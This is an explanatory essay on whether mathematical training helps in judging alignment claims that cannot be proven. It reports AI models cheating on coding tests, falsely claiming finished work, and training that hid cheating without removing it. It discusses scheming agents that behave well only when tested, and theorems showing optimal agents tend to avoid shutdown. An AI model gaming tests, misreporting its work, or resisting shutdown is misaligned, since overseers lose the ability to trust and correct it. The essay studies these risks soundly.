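# Mathematical training and the judgement of AI alignment claims that cannot be proven

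## What a proof settles and what alignment research claims

AI alignment is the problem of making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend, even when the system is more capable than they are. Definitions vary somewhat. Nguyen's *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* gives a narrow one, in which a system shares its designers' values, and a wide one, in which it serves humanity. Under either definition, alignment researchers claim, for instance, that a training method removes some bad behaviour, or that a test would expose a system that behaves well only while someone is watching. Other people, including some who decide how to build and release AI systems, then have to decide which of these claims to believe.

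Mathematicians settle most of their disputes with proofs, which alignment researchers mostly cannot do. One branch of alignment research, agent foundations, consists of mathematics about idealised reasoners and decision-makers, but most alignment claims rest on experiments and arguments in ordinary language. It is an open question whether mathematical training makes people better or worse at judging these claims.

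A theorist here is someone trained mainly in mathematics, logic or theoretical computer science (the mathematical study of what computers can do and how much time and memory they need to do it) who usually produces theorems. A machine-learning engineer may use a good deal of mathematics every day without being a theorist, because her results are judged by measurements.

### Proof, theorem and assumption

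A proof is a chain of deductions that starts from assumptions the prover takes as true and ends in a statement called a theorem. The theorem is certain, given those assumptions.

A short proof shows that the sum of any two even whole numbers is even. If m and n are even, then by definition there are whole numbers a and b with m = 2a and n = 2b. Then m + n = 2a + 2b = 2(a + b), which is twice a whole number and therefore even. The proof covers infinitely many pairs of numbers, which checking examples could never do.

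The proof establishes that the conclusion holds if the assumptions do. Whether the assumptions hold for a particular thing in the world is a separate question. When two raindrops and two more on a window pane run together into one, the mistake is in assuming that the drops would stay separate, not in the arithmetic.

For centuries, mathematicians relied on each other's agreement to check proofs, according to Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026). Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* counts mathematics among the fields where human evaluation has a strong record, even without help from software. Mathematicians can now also use a proof assistant, such as Lean, a program that checks mechanically whether each step of a fully written-out proof follows from the steps before it.

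Even when Lean accepts the code, people still have to check that it matches the proof in the paper. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI-written solution to a problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids, along with Lean code. A month later a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge showed that the code did not correspond to the paper's proof, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution, but a different one from the paper's. Even so, the fact that the code had passed was not a good reason to believe the paper.

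### Three kinds of support

Some alignment claims do have proofs behind them. Image classifiers, the programs that label pictures, have a known weakness: an attacker can alter a picture so slightly that no human notices, and the classifier will confidently give the wrong label. Among the formal methods that Nguyen lists is a remedy that researchers call certified robustness. For a classifier f, a picture x and a chosen limit ε, the certificate is a proof that

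f(x + δ) = f(x) for every change δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε,

where ‖δ‖ measures the size of the change. In words, no alteration smaller than the limit can change the label of that picture. Testing could never establish this, since the possible alterations are far too many to try.

An experiment can support a claim without a proof. Researchers change something in a real system, or put the system in a chosen situation, and measure what it does. One of Carlsmith's examples is a 2025 study in which Betley and colleagues gave language models further training on computer code with security flaws and found that the models became notably misaligned. The result is evidence about those models under that training. Extending it to other models is an inference that further experiments could support or undermine.

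A conceptual argument is a case for a conclusion that experiment and formal checking can do little to test when someone has to judge it, so the judge must rely on thought and argument. The worry about learned optimisation, which Hubinger and colleagues set out in 2019, began this way. Training selects a system for good performance, but the selected system may have an objective of its own that leads to the same behaviour as the intended objective during training and to different behaviour afterwards. A reader in 2019 could only ask whether each step was plausible and whether the paper had overlooked some reason why the two objectives would keep producing the same behaviour.

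Most important claims mix these kinds of support. Before a company releases a new model, for example, someone has to estimate how likely it is to be dangerous. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the AI Security Institute, a British government body, call this an overall safety assessment in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026). They define it as an estimate of the probability, given the evidence, that a new AI agent is not scheming, that is, not covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective.

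In a made-up case, a laboratory has three tests for scheming, and experiments on deliberately flawed models suggest that each test misses one schemer in ten. If the tests fail independently, the chance that a schemer passes all three is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in a thousand. If they all miss the same schemers, the chance is one in ten. The miss rate comes from experiment, and the multiplication rule is a theorem. But the hundredfold difference between the two answers depends on whether the failures are independent, which the laboratory has to argue because it has no real schemers to measure. Bowkis and colleagues regard this as a likely source of error in safety assessments. Different pieces of alignment evidence share assumptions and methods, and the researchers who interpret them share biases, so an assessment could be badly off even if no single piece of evidence is mistaken.

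### Correctness, fit and relevance

Anyone who judges such a claim faces three questions.

- Correctness: is the result right on its own terms? The deduction has to be valid, the experiment properly run, the argument free of gaps.
- Fit: does the result hold of real systems? For a theorem this means asking whether real systems satisfy its assumptions, and for an experiment whether the behaviour carries over from the laboratory to the systems that people use.
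- Relevance: does the result, if it is right and does hold of real systems, bear on the danger for which someone cites it?

Answering one of these doesn't answer the others. In the example of the three tests, the multiplication is correct, but the conclusion lacks fit if the tests share a blind spot. It lacks relevance if the laboratory is worried about a criminal using a perfectly obedient model, because a test for scheming doesn't measure whether a model will obey the wrong person.

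Certified robustness has the same two difficulties, fit and relevance, even though the certificate is a proof and therefore correct. On fit, Nguyen notes that this sort of formal verification is hard to scale up to modern AI systems and generally works only where someone can state precisely what correct behaviour would be. Relevance depends largely on the attacker. Someone who wants a chatbot to ignore its safety training will reword the request in any way that works, and a certificate about small changes gives no protection against large ones.

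Experiments also fit alignment claims imperfectly. Nobody can safely give a powerful system the opportunity to do serious harm to see whether it would. Researchers therefore measure stand-ins, such as a model's honesty under questioning or signals from inside its network, and judge what these indicate about the behaviour they care about. Bowkis and colleagues treat that judgement as one of the hardest parts of the work.

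The three questions are also separate in mathematics and physics. In October 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its models had proved that Yang–Mills theory, the equations with which physicists describe three of the four fundamental forces, has a firm mathematical foundation. On 10 November a committee of five outside physicists convened by OpenAI said it was satisfied. According to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, the committee checked that the roughly one million lines of Lean code corresponded to the problem in question. Its members said they "do not claim to fully understand" the 1,147-page written proof. So Lean checked the deductions, and the physicists checked that they were about the right problem. As for relevance, physicists already trusted the theory because its predictions match measurements with extraordinary accuracy. Edward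 Witten, who helped write the official statement of the problem, called the proof a very important milestone but expected it to change little in how physicists work.

A mathematical education exercises these three kinds of judgement unequally. Students practise judging correctness for years and quickly find out when they are wrong. They get far less practice deciding whether an assumption is true of a messy object such as a trained neural network, and hardly any deciding whether a true result matters to a practical danger.

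### Two opposed answers

One answer to the question about theorists is that rigour catches bad arguments that other people let pass. A theorist learns to ask what each word means, which assumptions a step depends on and whether the step holds in awkward cases. Conceptual arguments about AI badly need this treatment because people use their central words in different senses. Nguyen compares several verdicts on whether present AI systems are intelligent. Geoffrey Hinton thinks that language models are, while Yann LeCun has said that current systems are not even as smart as a house cat. Nguyen attributes the conflict to people using the same word while giving weight to different things, such as performance, reasoning and efficiency. Someone used to asking for definitions would notice this early. Nguyen expects such care only to make disagreements more precise, not to end them, but that would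 still help in a field where experiments may never expose a faulty argument.

The opposing answer is that rigour makes people discount claims they cannot prove and overrate those they can. Theorists learn a nearly all-or-nothing standard, under which a proof with an unrepaired gap is not a proof. Nearly every alignment claim fails that standard, including those with good evidence. The few that pass are theorems about simplified systems, and a reader may then extend a theorem's certainty to the informal claim it was supposed to support.

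Waiting for proof has disadvantages. Someone who withheld belief in Yang–Mills theory until November 2026 would have gone without one of the best-tested theories in physics. In AI, researchers predict some of the results of expensive training runs from scaling laws, formulas that relate a network's error to its size, its data and the computing power used to train it. Nguyen says these laws are significant because they have held up well in practice across many orders of magnitude. Researchers still dispute their exact form, but anyone who ignored them because they were unproven would have forecast AI less accurately than people who knew much less mathematics.

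Both answers could be right, since the same person could be unusually good at finding a faulty step in an argument and unusually bad at judging how much weight to give an argument that has no faulty step but is unproven. How useful mathematical training is then depends largely on which mistakes do the most damage in alignment research. Theorists should be valuable judges if the worst mistakes are faulty inferences, but their training may not help, and could do harm, if the worst mistakes are errors of weighting, such as giving too much credit to an elegant result about the wrong kind of system. Mathematical habits may also not carry over to other subjects, in which case both answers are wrong.

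There are few alignment claims whose worth everyone agrees on, so theorists are hard to score directly, and the evidence on their judgement has to be mostly indirect. Carlsmith observes that people disagree about which existing alignment research is good. In his experience, some think conceptual work is basically the only kind that matters, while others think it is basically irrelevant.

### Why the question is pressing in 2026

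Until recently, nearly all the research that experts assessed came from people, who produced it slowly and could answer questions about it. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 mathematical manuscripts at once, largely the work of a model it had not released. About 42% of the main results came with Lean code, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). The next day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because one sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on. It also revised 14 more, as Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* reports. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects most of the results to be correct or repairable, but some of the proofs to contain errors, perhaps serious ones. He is concerned about the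 majority that Lean has not checked.

More Lean code would answer only part of that concern. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* points out that independent mathematicians would still have to assess the findings, their assumptions and their significance. OpenAI had already acknowledged the need for human judges in February, when it published its model's attempts at ten research-level problems. It wrote in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that "correctness is hard to establish without expert review".

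All of this concerned mathematics, where experts agree on what an error is. Reviewers of alignment research will often lack such agreement, and a leading proposal for making very powerful AI safe is to let AI agents do a growing share of that research. Bowkis and colleagues point out that much of it consists of "fuzzy tasks", which lack clear criteria of success, and they expect errors in AI-made work to be harder to find than errors in human work. Developers train the agents partly on human approval, so the mistakes that remain will tend to be those that human reviewers overlook. There will also be much more work to review. OpenAI lost three manuscripts because of the sign error in October, which was found within a day. An over-optimistic safety assessment could lead a company to release a misaligned system before anyone had found the mistake.

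## Research results that can be checked and results that cannot

Once someone points out a sign error, any mathematician in the field can look at the line and agree that the sign is wrong. Two competent people may keep disagreeing about whether a safety assessment relies too heavily on a doubtful assumption, because there is no such line to check. Carlsmith thinks this difference matters a great deal for which parts of alignment research people can safely hand over to AI systems. His 2025 essay sorts research by how people can evaluate it.

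### Carlsmith's division

Results are easiest to judge in the fields he calls "number go up", where the judge checks whether a measurement improved. His standard example is reducing a language model's error in predicting internet text. Some alignment work is also like this, such as making a model cheat less often on its tasks.

Evaluating a result in biology, physics or most other sciences takes more judgement, because one has to ask whether the experiment was good, whether the interpretation fits the other data and what that interpretation predicts. Carlsmith calls this kind of work "normal science" and includes mathematics in it. He thinks people have a fairly strong record of evaluating it because scientists keep testing their ideas against the world and have formal methods, meaning the kinds of checking that mathematicians and logicians use.

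A lot of alignment research can be checked as well. In an example Carlsmith gives, Baker and colleagues (2025) trained a model to stop showing bad intentions in its written reasoning, and found that the training hid the cheating without removing it. Other researchers can rerun and vary that experiment to see whether the result holds. Carlsmith even thinks alignment researchers are better placed than neuroscientists, since they can inspect and alter a model's internals and run their experiments at the speed of a computer.

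The remaining research is conceptual, and experiments and formal methods do little to check it. Carlsmith's main examples are philosophy, futurism and some political debates, where disagreements are much harder to resolve than in the sciences.

Carlsmith defines conceptual research by how people evaluate the work, not by the kind of thinking that produced it. He gives the example of Einstein's theory of relativity, which was a conceptual breakthrough because it changed the concepts of space and time. It was not conceptual research in Carlsmith's sense, because other physicists could check the mathematics and test the predictions.

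Some research cannot be tested when it is published but can be tested later. In 2018 Irving and colleagues proposed having two AI systems debate a question in front of a human judge, who might then reach a right answer they could not have found alone. Carlsmith lists this as conceptual research because nobody could usefully test it when it appeared. Anyone deciding in 2018 whether to fund the idea had only arguments to go on. Researchers have since begun to test such methods on real models.

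Mathematical work can be conceptual research too. Carlsmith's list includes attempts to formalise agency and a 2016 attempt by Garrabrant and colleagues to formalise reasoning under logical uncertainty, which concerns how a reasoner should assign probabilities to mathematical statements it has not yet proved or refuted. Referees can check any theorems in such work, but they can't prove that a definition of agency captures what people were worried about when they used the word. Much of what a theorist contributes to alignment may be definitions, so her work there can't necessarily be checked as reliably as her work in mathematics.

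### Can people verify conceptual progress?

A commenter on the essay thought it understated how much ordinary science depends on conceptual progress. The commenter had wanted to know how long nerve cells take to reabsorb a neurotransmitter, a chemical they use to signal to each other. Some sources gave about 1 millisecond and others about 10. Repeating the experiments would not help, since both measurements are repeatable. The commenter thought the smaller figure is really the time the chemical takes to drift out of the gap between two cells, and that people who cite it wrongly assume the chemical leaves mainly by reabsorption. To find such an error, someone has to suspect that a measurement doesn't measure what the researchers think it does.

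Carlsmith's definition allows such thoughts within normal science. He replied that once someone has proposed the explanation, experimenters could plausibly test it.

The commenter was not satisfied, because people can verify an idea only if somebody proposes it. Suppose a researcher asks an AI system whether a paper is missing an important idea. If the system names one, the researcher can usually check whether it matters, but if it answers that the paper looks fine, the researcher has no specific idea to check. The commenter had already seen language models approve an analysis that contained a basic confusion. Training an AI on insights that people can verify might therefore produce a system that offers only sound insights but still overlooks a great deal.

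Carlsmith answered that other research has the same problem. An AI that suggests a more efficient network design may also have overlooked a better one, and companies have a strong incentive to get good suggestions from their systems. Another participant proposed requiring only that the AI be not much worse than human researchers at raising important points.

The comparison with network design seems weaker for safety than for discovery. A company that misses a better design loses some efficiency, but missing a flaw in a safety argument may lead it to release a dangerous system. Carlsmith himself writes in his essay that such a mistake might leave no chance to try again.

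The commenter's complaint does not apply to formal proof. When Lean accepts a proof, it confirms that the deduction has no missing step. Nobody can give that assurance about a conceptual argument. Mathematicians are used to having it, at least in principle, but like everyone else they have to judge alignment claims without it.

### How honest research could mislead

Bowkis and colleagues argue that a programme of alignment research done by AIs could end in disaster even if no AI sabotages it. They imagine a sequence of AI agents in which the first helps people study whether the second is safe, the second helps with the third, and people hand over more of the work at each step. For every new agent, someone has to combine the evidence into an overall safety assessment. They ask how that assessment could still be badly wrong.

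The argument starts by distinguishing crisp tasks from fuzzy ones. Experts reliably agree on whether someone has done a crisp task correctly, such as writing the code for an experiment. They may reasonably disagree about a fuzzy task, such as deciding what a paper's results imply. Some fuzzy tasks cause no trouble. For example, people recognise pictures of buses very well, even though hardly anyone could state exactly what makes something a picture of a bus. The argument is about fuzzy tasks on which human judgement also goes wrong systematically, so "fuzzy task" means one of those from here on.

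Scientists have made systematic errors of judgement before. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed in the aether, a medium that was supposed to carry light, and gave it up only after the experiments of Michelson and Morley in 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905. Physics recovered because later work kept exposing earlier mistakes. Bowkis and colleagues think that alignment researchers cannot count on this, because a mistake might be discovered only after a system is released.

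The next step concerns proxies, which researchers measure in place of dangerous behaviour, and the judgement of what they indicate. Even tasks that look well defined require such judgements. When an agent attacks a model to find bad behaviour, someone has to choose which behaviours to look for, build a setting where they could appear, interpret what the model did and decide how to present it. The paper's view here is more pessimistic than that of Carlsmith, who compares experimental alignment research with physics and biology. Carlsmith agrees, though, that the last stage, fitting varied evidence into one assessment of risk, is partly a conceptual task.

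Bowkis and colleagues expect the agents to pick up errors from human judgement and also to make new ones that human reviewers wouldn't think to look for. For instance, an agent might put the word "scheming" in the file name of a test for scheming, which could reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested. The agents might also rely on arguments that no human can follow.

The paper cites AI companies' reports on their own models as evidence that current models already produce misleading work. On impossible coding tasks, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished the task in 29% of samples. Because people caught these failures, the figures support only part of the paper's argument, which is mainly about errors that people don't catch.

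The last step is about combining results. This can go wrong even when every result is right, as with the three tests for scheming that shared a blind spot. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each give some evidence that the next agent is not scheming, but that all rely on the same theory of what drives an agent's behaviour. If that theory is wrong, all ten papers could be misleading in the same direction.

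### How much a shared assumption can cost

Some invented numbers show the size of the effect. Suppose researchers report three findings about a system, and each finding would appear with probability 0.9 if the system were safe and 0.18 if it were unsafe, which makes it five times as likely if the system is safe. A judge who starts with even odds and treats the findings as independent gets odds of 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 to 1 in favour of safety, or a less than 1% chance that the system is unsafe.

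Now suppose all three findings depend on the assumption that the system cannot tell a test from real use, and that this assumption has a 20% chance of being false. If it is false, an unsafe system will behave well whenever it recognises a test, so each finding appears with probability 0.9 whether the system is safe or not. Then

P(all three findings, if safe) = 0.9³ = 0.729

P(all three findings, if unsafe) = 0.8 × 0.18³ + 0.2 × 0.9³ ≈ 0.005 + 0.146 ≈ 0.150

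The ratio of 0.729 to 0.150 is about 4.8, so the odds fall from 125 to 1 to about 4.8 to 1. The chance that the system is unsafe is now about 17%, more than twenty times what the judge thought. Almost all of that chance comes from the case where the assumption is false.

More findings of the same sort hardly help:

| Number of findings | Odds of safety if independent | Odds of safety with the shared assumption |
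|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 to 1 | 2.8 to 1 |
| 2 | 25 to 1 | 4.3 to 1 |
| 3 | 125 to 1 | 4.8 to 1 |
| 10 | about 9.8 million to 1 | just under 5 to 1 |

The odds in the last column never reach 5 to 1, however many findings the researchers add, because a false assumption would explain all the findings at once. If researchers could instead reduce the chance that the assumption is false from 20% to 10%, the original three findings alone would give odds of about 9.3 to 1.

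A theorist would probably notice that ceiling more quickly than many other people. But the result depends on the 20%, which no theorem supplies. Someone has to estimate how likely it is that a particular system can recognise a test. The judge also has to know that the findings share the assumption, and Bowkis and colleagues stress that many such connections will be unknown. These connections can also change suddenly. If a new agent learned to influence its own training, every paper that had ruled this out would become unreliable at the same time.

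One way round the problem would be to base the assessment on a few key papers, so that people could trace the connections between them. But if an AI agent chose the papers, the assessment would depend on its judgement of which ones mattered. Bowkis and colleagues also point to Bayesian belief networks, which are diagrams of how uncertain claims depend on one another. Engineers have proposed using them for safety cases in other fields. Such a network makes the known connections explicit, but people still have to identify which ones to include.

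The argument shows that honest research could mislead in this way, but not how often it would. Human researchers also share assumptions. There are plausible reasons to think AI agents would do worse, such as their common training data, but nobody has yet compared the two on this kind of research.

### Degrees of checking in mathematics

Bowkis and colleagues give proving a mathematical result as an example of a crisp task, but judging a new proof can be slow and uncertain, as the organisers of First Proof found. First Proof tests AI systems on research problems whose solutions mathematicians have found but not yet published. *First Proof* (2026), the February paper that introduced the test, restricted it to the final and best-specified stage of research, in which mathematicians already understand the question. The test therefore leaves out choosing questions and definitions, the part of mathematics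 closest to conceptual research.

The organisers did not formally grade the first ten problems. According to The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI*, AI systems confidently produced proofs for all ten in the organisers' own trials, and two of the proofs were correct. After consulting experts, OpenAI announced that at least six of its own solutions were likely to be correct. Other mathematicians soon found possible holes in at least one of the six.

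For the second round, in June, the organisers set up a review similar to a mathematics journal's. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes how 30 specialists graded 39 solutions from four AI systems. Two or three referees read each solution without knowing which system had written it. They could call it essentially flawless, ask for minor or major revisions, or reject it. When some referees asked where the boundaries lay, the organisers told them to call a mathematical gap minor only if they were confident that a competent mathematician could repair it and that the repair would not need review. A grade could therefore depend on a referee's guess about whether another mathematician could repair a gap.

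For seven of the ten problems, at least one of the four systems passed. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI in formal mathematics, warns against reading this as a 70% score for any one system, because it combines the results of all four.

The referees' complaints are perhaps more useful than the scores. Abouzaid and colleagues report that the AI systems tended to work through routine steps in meticulous detail and pass quickly over the hardest ones, sometimes with a remark that a key claim followed from standard arguments. One solution to a probability problem depended on a lemma attributed to published work. The lemma did not seem to appear in the cited source, and the referees constructed a counterexample to it. They caught the error because they knew the field and because a single counterexample is enough to refute a general mathematical claim. Reviewers of a safety assessment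 will seldom be able to refute a claim so decisively.

In the third round, whose results came out in October, an incorrect solution could lower a system's score, while a blank answer counted as zero, as *From Solvers to Research* explains. This rule takes account of the work that a wrong proof makes for its readers. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that ProofCouncil, a program that uses several AI models, had nine correct solutions and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had seven. A system called Siege got three right and declined to answer five. Because the problems and the scoring had both changed since June, these figures don't show how much the systems had improved.

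Researchers are also trying to automate the refereeing. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) describes a test for AI graders that was built from the second round's referee reports. Before looking for errors, the graders separately check that the proof addresses the assigned problem, because a faultless proof of some other statement would otherwise pass.

*K2-Horizon* (2026) reports how well eleven AI models found the known problems in 200 papers. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, found 77.4% of the problems, but it found every known problem in only 46% of the papers. Even together, the eleven models missed a tenth of the problems. An AI referee that finds no further errors therefore gives limited assurance that there are none, much as the commenter on Carlsmith's essay had feared. The average model found 50% of the problems in formal results, but only 35% of the places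 where the prose claimed more than the mathematics supported. This difference matters for alignment because most of the important claims there are in the prose.

A proof assistant removes much of this uncertainty, but only for statements that someone has written in its language. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) reports that OpenAI's 722 October manuscripts covered 372 problems, 127 of which came with machine-checkable code. That is about a third of the problems. Infobae reported a figure of 42% of main results, perhaps because the two figures count different things. For the rest, mathematicians have to read the proofs, and many of the papers are more than 100 pages long. Judging a result's significance can be much quicker than checking its proof. According to Roberts, in *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’: Mathematics reels after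 new OpenAI release*, Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University said that a human who had proved one of the results would have earned an instant Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics. Hindustan Times expects mathematicians to need years to work out what the whole collection has achieved.

Zvi (2026), in *New Math from OpenAI*, notes that the three manuscripts OpenAI withdrew all had no Lean proofs. This is weaker evidence for Lean than three separate errors would be, because a single sign error led to all three withdrawals. More than half of the main results had no Lean code, so one error could easily have fallen among them by chance. The better reason to trust the results with Lean proofs is that Lean would have rejected a deduction with a wrong sign.

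When readers can't check a result directly, they can examine the process that produced it. Carlsmith distinguishes evaluating an output from evaluating the process behind it, for example by considering the reputation of a textbook's authors. OpenAI gave readers little information about its process. It posed about 4,000 problems to its agents, according to Hindustan Times, but has not said which ones they failed to solve, and it published the agents' internal reasoning for only ten of the solved problems.

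The number of failures matters when estimating how many of the announced proofs are wrong. Suppose, for illustration, that every failed attempt produced a wrong proof and that OpenAI's screening let through one in every hundred wrong proofs. With more than 3,600 failures, about 36 wrong proofs would have ended up among the announced solutions. All of them would be among the 245 problems without code, where they would make up about 15%. If OpenAI had posed only 400 problems and solved the same 372, the same screening would have let through hardly any wrong proofs.

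### What people can check in three kinds of output

Suppose a researcher proves in Lean that a monitoring program will catch every act of sabotage of a precisely defined type. Lean checks the deduction, but people must still confirm, as with the Navier–Stokes code, that "sabotage" means the same thing in the code as in the paper. This usually takes much less work than reading the proof, and a theorist should be good at it. The proof contains no evidence about whether the monitor a company actually runs satisfies the theorem's assumptions.

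Experiments give outsiders more to examine but leave them less certain. In August 2026 Chen Yueh-Han and others published a study of automated researchers, AI agents that look for ways to mitigate alignment failures. Other researchers can rerun the code from this type of experiment, recompute the scores and try the remedy on tests that the agents never saw. If the failure returns on the new tests, the remedy did not work as claimed. If it doesn't return, the agents may have removed its cause, or they may have found a way to satisfy the measurement, as in the experiment by Baker and colleagues, where training hid the cheating. More tests can help to distinguish these explanations, but they can't show directly how the remedy would work on a far more capable model.

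Who designs the measurement therefore matters a good deal. Bowkis and colleagues note that people still devise the measures on which agents try to improve. One such measure compares a strong model trained under weak supervision with the same model trained under good supervision, and records how much of the gap the researchers have closed. Bowkis and colleagues expect agents to devise such measures themselves eventually. A flaw in the measure would then affect every later study that used it, and rerunning those studies' code would not reveal the flaw.

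The paper's case for expecting hard-to-find errors in AI-made research is itself an example of the third kind of output, a conceptual argument about future systems. Readers can look up the reported rates of cheating and confirm that shared assumptions make a safety assessment overconfident, but they can't yet observe the agents whose research the conclusion is about.

Bowkis and colleagues suggest experiments that would test parts of the argument now. In one, non-experts would use AI help to judge work that experts can already judge, and researchers would compare the two sets of verdicts. In another, one team would have an AI hide errors in a collection of papers, and a second team would try to find them. If the second team usually succeeded, there would be less reason to worry. That would not settle the matter, because somebody always knows the right answer in these experiments, while the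 paper is concerned with research where nobody does.

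## The step from a theorem to a real AI system

A theorem about AI usually rests on at least one idealisation, a simplifying assumption that is needed for the proof but that mathematicians know is false of real systems. Physicists also idealise when they ignore air resistance to calculate how fast an object falls, which works well for a stone but badly for a feather. Anyone applying a theorem about an idealised agent to a trained neural network has to judge whether the network resembles that agent closely enough for the conclusion to hold.

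### A bound from 200 tests

The difficulty already appears in a very small theorem. Suppose a laboratory gives an AI agent 200 tasks in which it could delete a customer's files without permission, and it never does. Let p be the chance of a bad act on any one task. If the tasks are independent, the chance of 200 clean results is (1 − p)^200, which shrinks as p grows. It reaches 5% when

(1 − p)^200 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/200) ≈ 0.015

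If the true rate were above about 1.5%, fewer than one in twenty such series of tests would come out clean. Statisticians therefore call 1.5% a 95% upper bound on the rate. (The probability that the rate is below 1.5% also depends on what one believed before the tests, so it need not be 95%.) For n clean tests the bound is roughly 3/n, so the laboratory would need about 3,000 clean tests to lower it to 0.1%.

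The derivation assumes the trials are independent. If the laboratory actually ran 20 tasks ten times each, and each task gave the same result every time, it has only 20 independent trials, and the bound rises to about 14%.

It also assumes p is the same in the tests as in real use. Suppose the agent deletes files only when it sees signs of a real customer. Then p is zero in the tests, and the chance of a clean record is (1 − 0)^200 = 1. The record would be just as clean if the agent deleted every real customer's files, so the bound does not limit p in deployment.

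Often the tests cover some of the real work but not all of it. If they represent nine tenths of what customers ask for, and nobody has tested the remaining tenth, the best available bound on the overall rate is

0.9 × 1.5% + 0.1 × 100% ≈ 11.3%

Running 20,000 more tests of the same kind would still leave it just above 10%. Someone who knows how customers use the agent has to supply the nine-tenths figure.

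### What the power-seeking theorems prove

The same gap is harder to see in larger theorems about AI. Many fears about advanced AI depend on what philosophers call instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different final goals would tend to pursue some of the same intermediate goals. Acquiring resources and avoiding shutdown, for example, would help with almost any final goal. Marvin Minsky, a pioneer of AI, imagined a machine turning the whole planet into computer parts to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers. Sceptics replied that such stories project human ambition onto machines.

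Turner, Smith and colleagues tried to clarify the argument with mathematics in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2019), which they revised heavily before a leading machine-learning conference accepted it in 2021. They modelled the world as a Markov decision process, in which an agent moves among a finite number of states. In each state the agent picks an action, which leads to the next state, perhaps with some randomness. A reward function gives each state a number. A policy is a rule for picking actions, and an optimal policy collects the most reward over time.

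In a toy version, the agent first chooses between two actions. "Stop" leads to a single end state in which the agent is switched off. "Continue" leads to a room where it can choose any of three other end states. The agent stays in its end state forever, so in the long run only the reward there matters. If the four rewards are unknown and we treat them as independent draws from the same continuous distribution, each end state is equally likely to have the highest reward. Three of the four follow "continue", so the probability that the optimal policy continues is 3/4. If 99 end states followed "continue", the probability would be 99%.

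The real theorem counts reorderings of the rewards, so it needs no random draws. The rewards 1, 2, 3 and 4 can be assigned to the four end states in 24 ways, and in 18 of them the 4 goes to a state reached through "continue". The proof uses the fact that whenever stopping is best, swapping the reward of the "off" state with that of one of the other end states makes continuing best. Every assignment that favours stopping therefore has a partner that favours continuing, so stopping can't be best in a majority of assignments.

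Turner and colleagues proved this for a broad class of environments. Suppose the outcomes available after one action include a relabelled copy of those available after another. Then, under certain conditions on how the outcomes overlap, at least as many reorderings of any reward function favour the action with more options as favour the other. In many environments shutdown is a single state with no exit, so for most reorderings the policy that maximises long-run average reward avoids it. In the paper's Pac-Man example, being caught by a ghost leads to one "game over" screen, while staying alive leaves thousands of possible outcomes. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, even those unrelated to the game's usual score.

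"Power" has a narrow meaning in these results. For a state s,

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × the average over reward functions R of [V(s) − R(s)]

where V(s) is the most reward the agent can collect starting from s, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much weight it gives to later rewards. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for where the agent already is, and the factor in front keeps the total finite. If the rewards in the toy example are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the power of the "off" state is 1/2 and the power of the room is 3/4. Power here is the ability to achieve a range of goals, which can increase without anyone else losing control of anything.

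### From optimal policies to trained networks

Turner and colleagues acknowledged that their results apply only to optimal policies in finite environments that the agent can fully observe. In real tasks, the agent usually cannot observe everything, and even learned policies that beat every human are rarely optimal. The proof might also fail to apply when the environment behaves randomly. If the ghosts in Pac-Man moved unpredictably, for example, no plan would be certain to reach one particular ending, and the outcomes might no longer match up in the way the proof requires. Turner and colleagues expected their main conclusions to generalise, but they did not prove this.

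Trained networks also violate a less obvious assumption, that the reward function describes what the agent is trying to achieve. Alex Turner, the paper's lead author, argued against this assumption in a 2022 essay, *Reward is not the optimization target*. In reinforcement learning, reward is a signal that the training algorithm uses to adjust the network. Rewarding a robot for picking up litter strengthens whatever computations led it to do so, such as those for recognising litter and moving towards it. The result may be a robot that seeks litter rather than reward. Turner later added a footnote to the theorem paper saying that reward functions describe a trained agent's goals in some cases, such as chess with a reward for winning, but not in others. Longterm Wiki's *Turner et al. formal results* reproduces the footnote.

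An assumption can be false without changing the result much, and the toy example gives a rough idea of which ones matter. If the agent is not optimal and decides by coin toss one time in five, the chance that it continues falls only from 75% to 0.8 × 75% + 0.2 × 50% = 70%. But if instead its developers want it to stop, and training gives it that preference 95% of the time and random preferences otherwise, the chance that it continues is less than 4%. Adding a thousand end states behind "continue" can't raise this above 5%, although with random rewards the same change would make continuing almost certain.

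The conclusion therefore depends heavily on treating all reorderings alike, and much less on perfect optimality. Turner and colleagues noted that some reorderings may be likelier than others and that designers usually try to specify a good reward function. They added that it may still be hard to avoid encouraging bad kinds of power-seeking. How hard it is depends on how training works, which the theorem doesn't cover. In the toy example, someone would have to measure the 95%, and even the remaining 5% would be alarming for a dangerous system.

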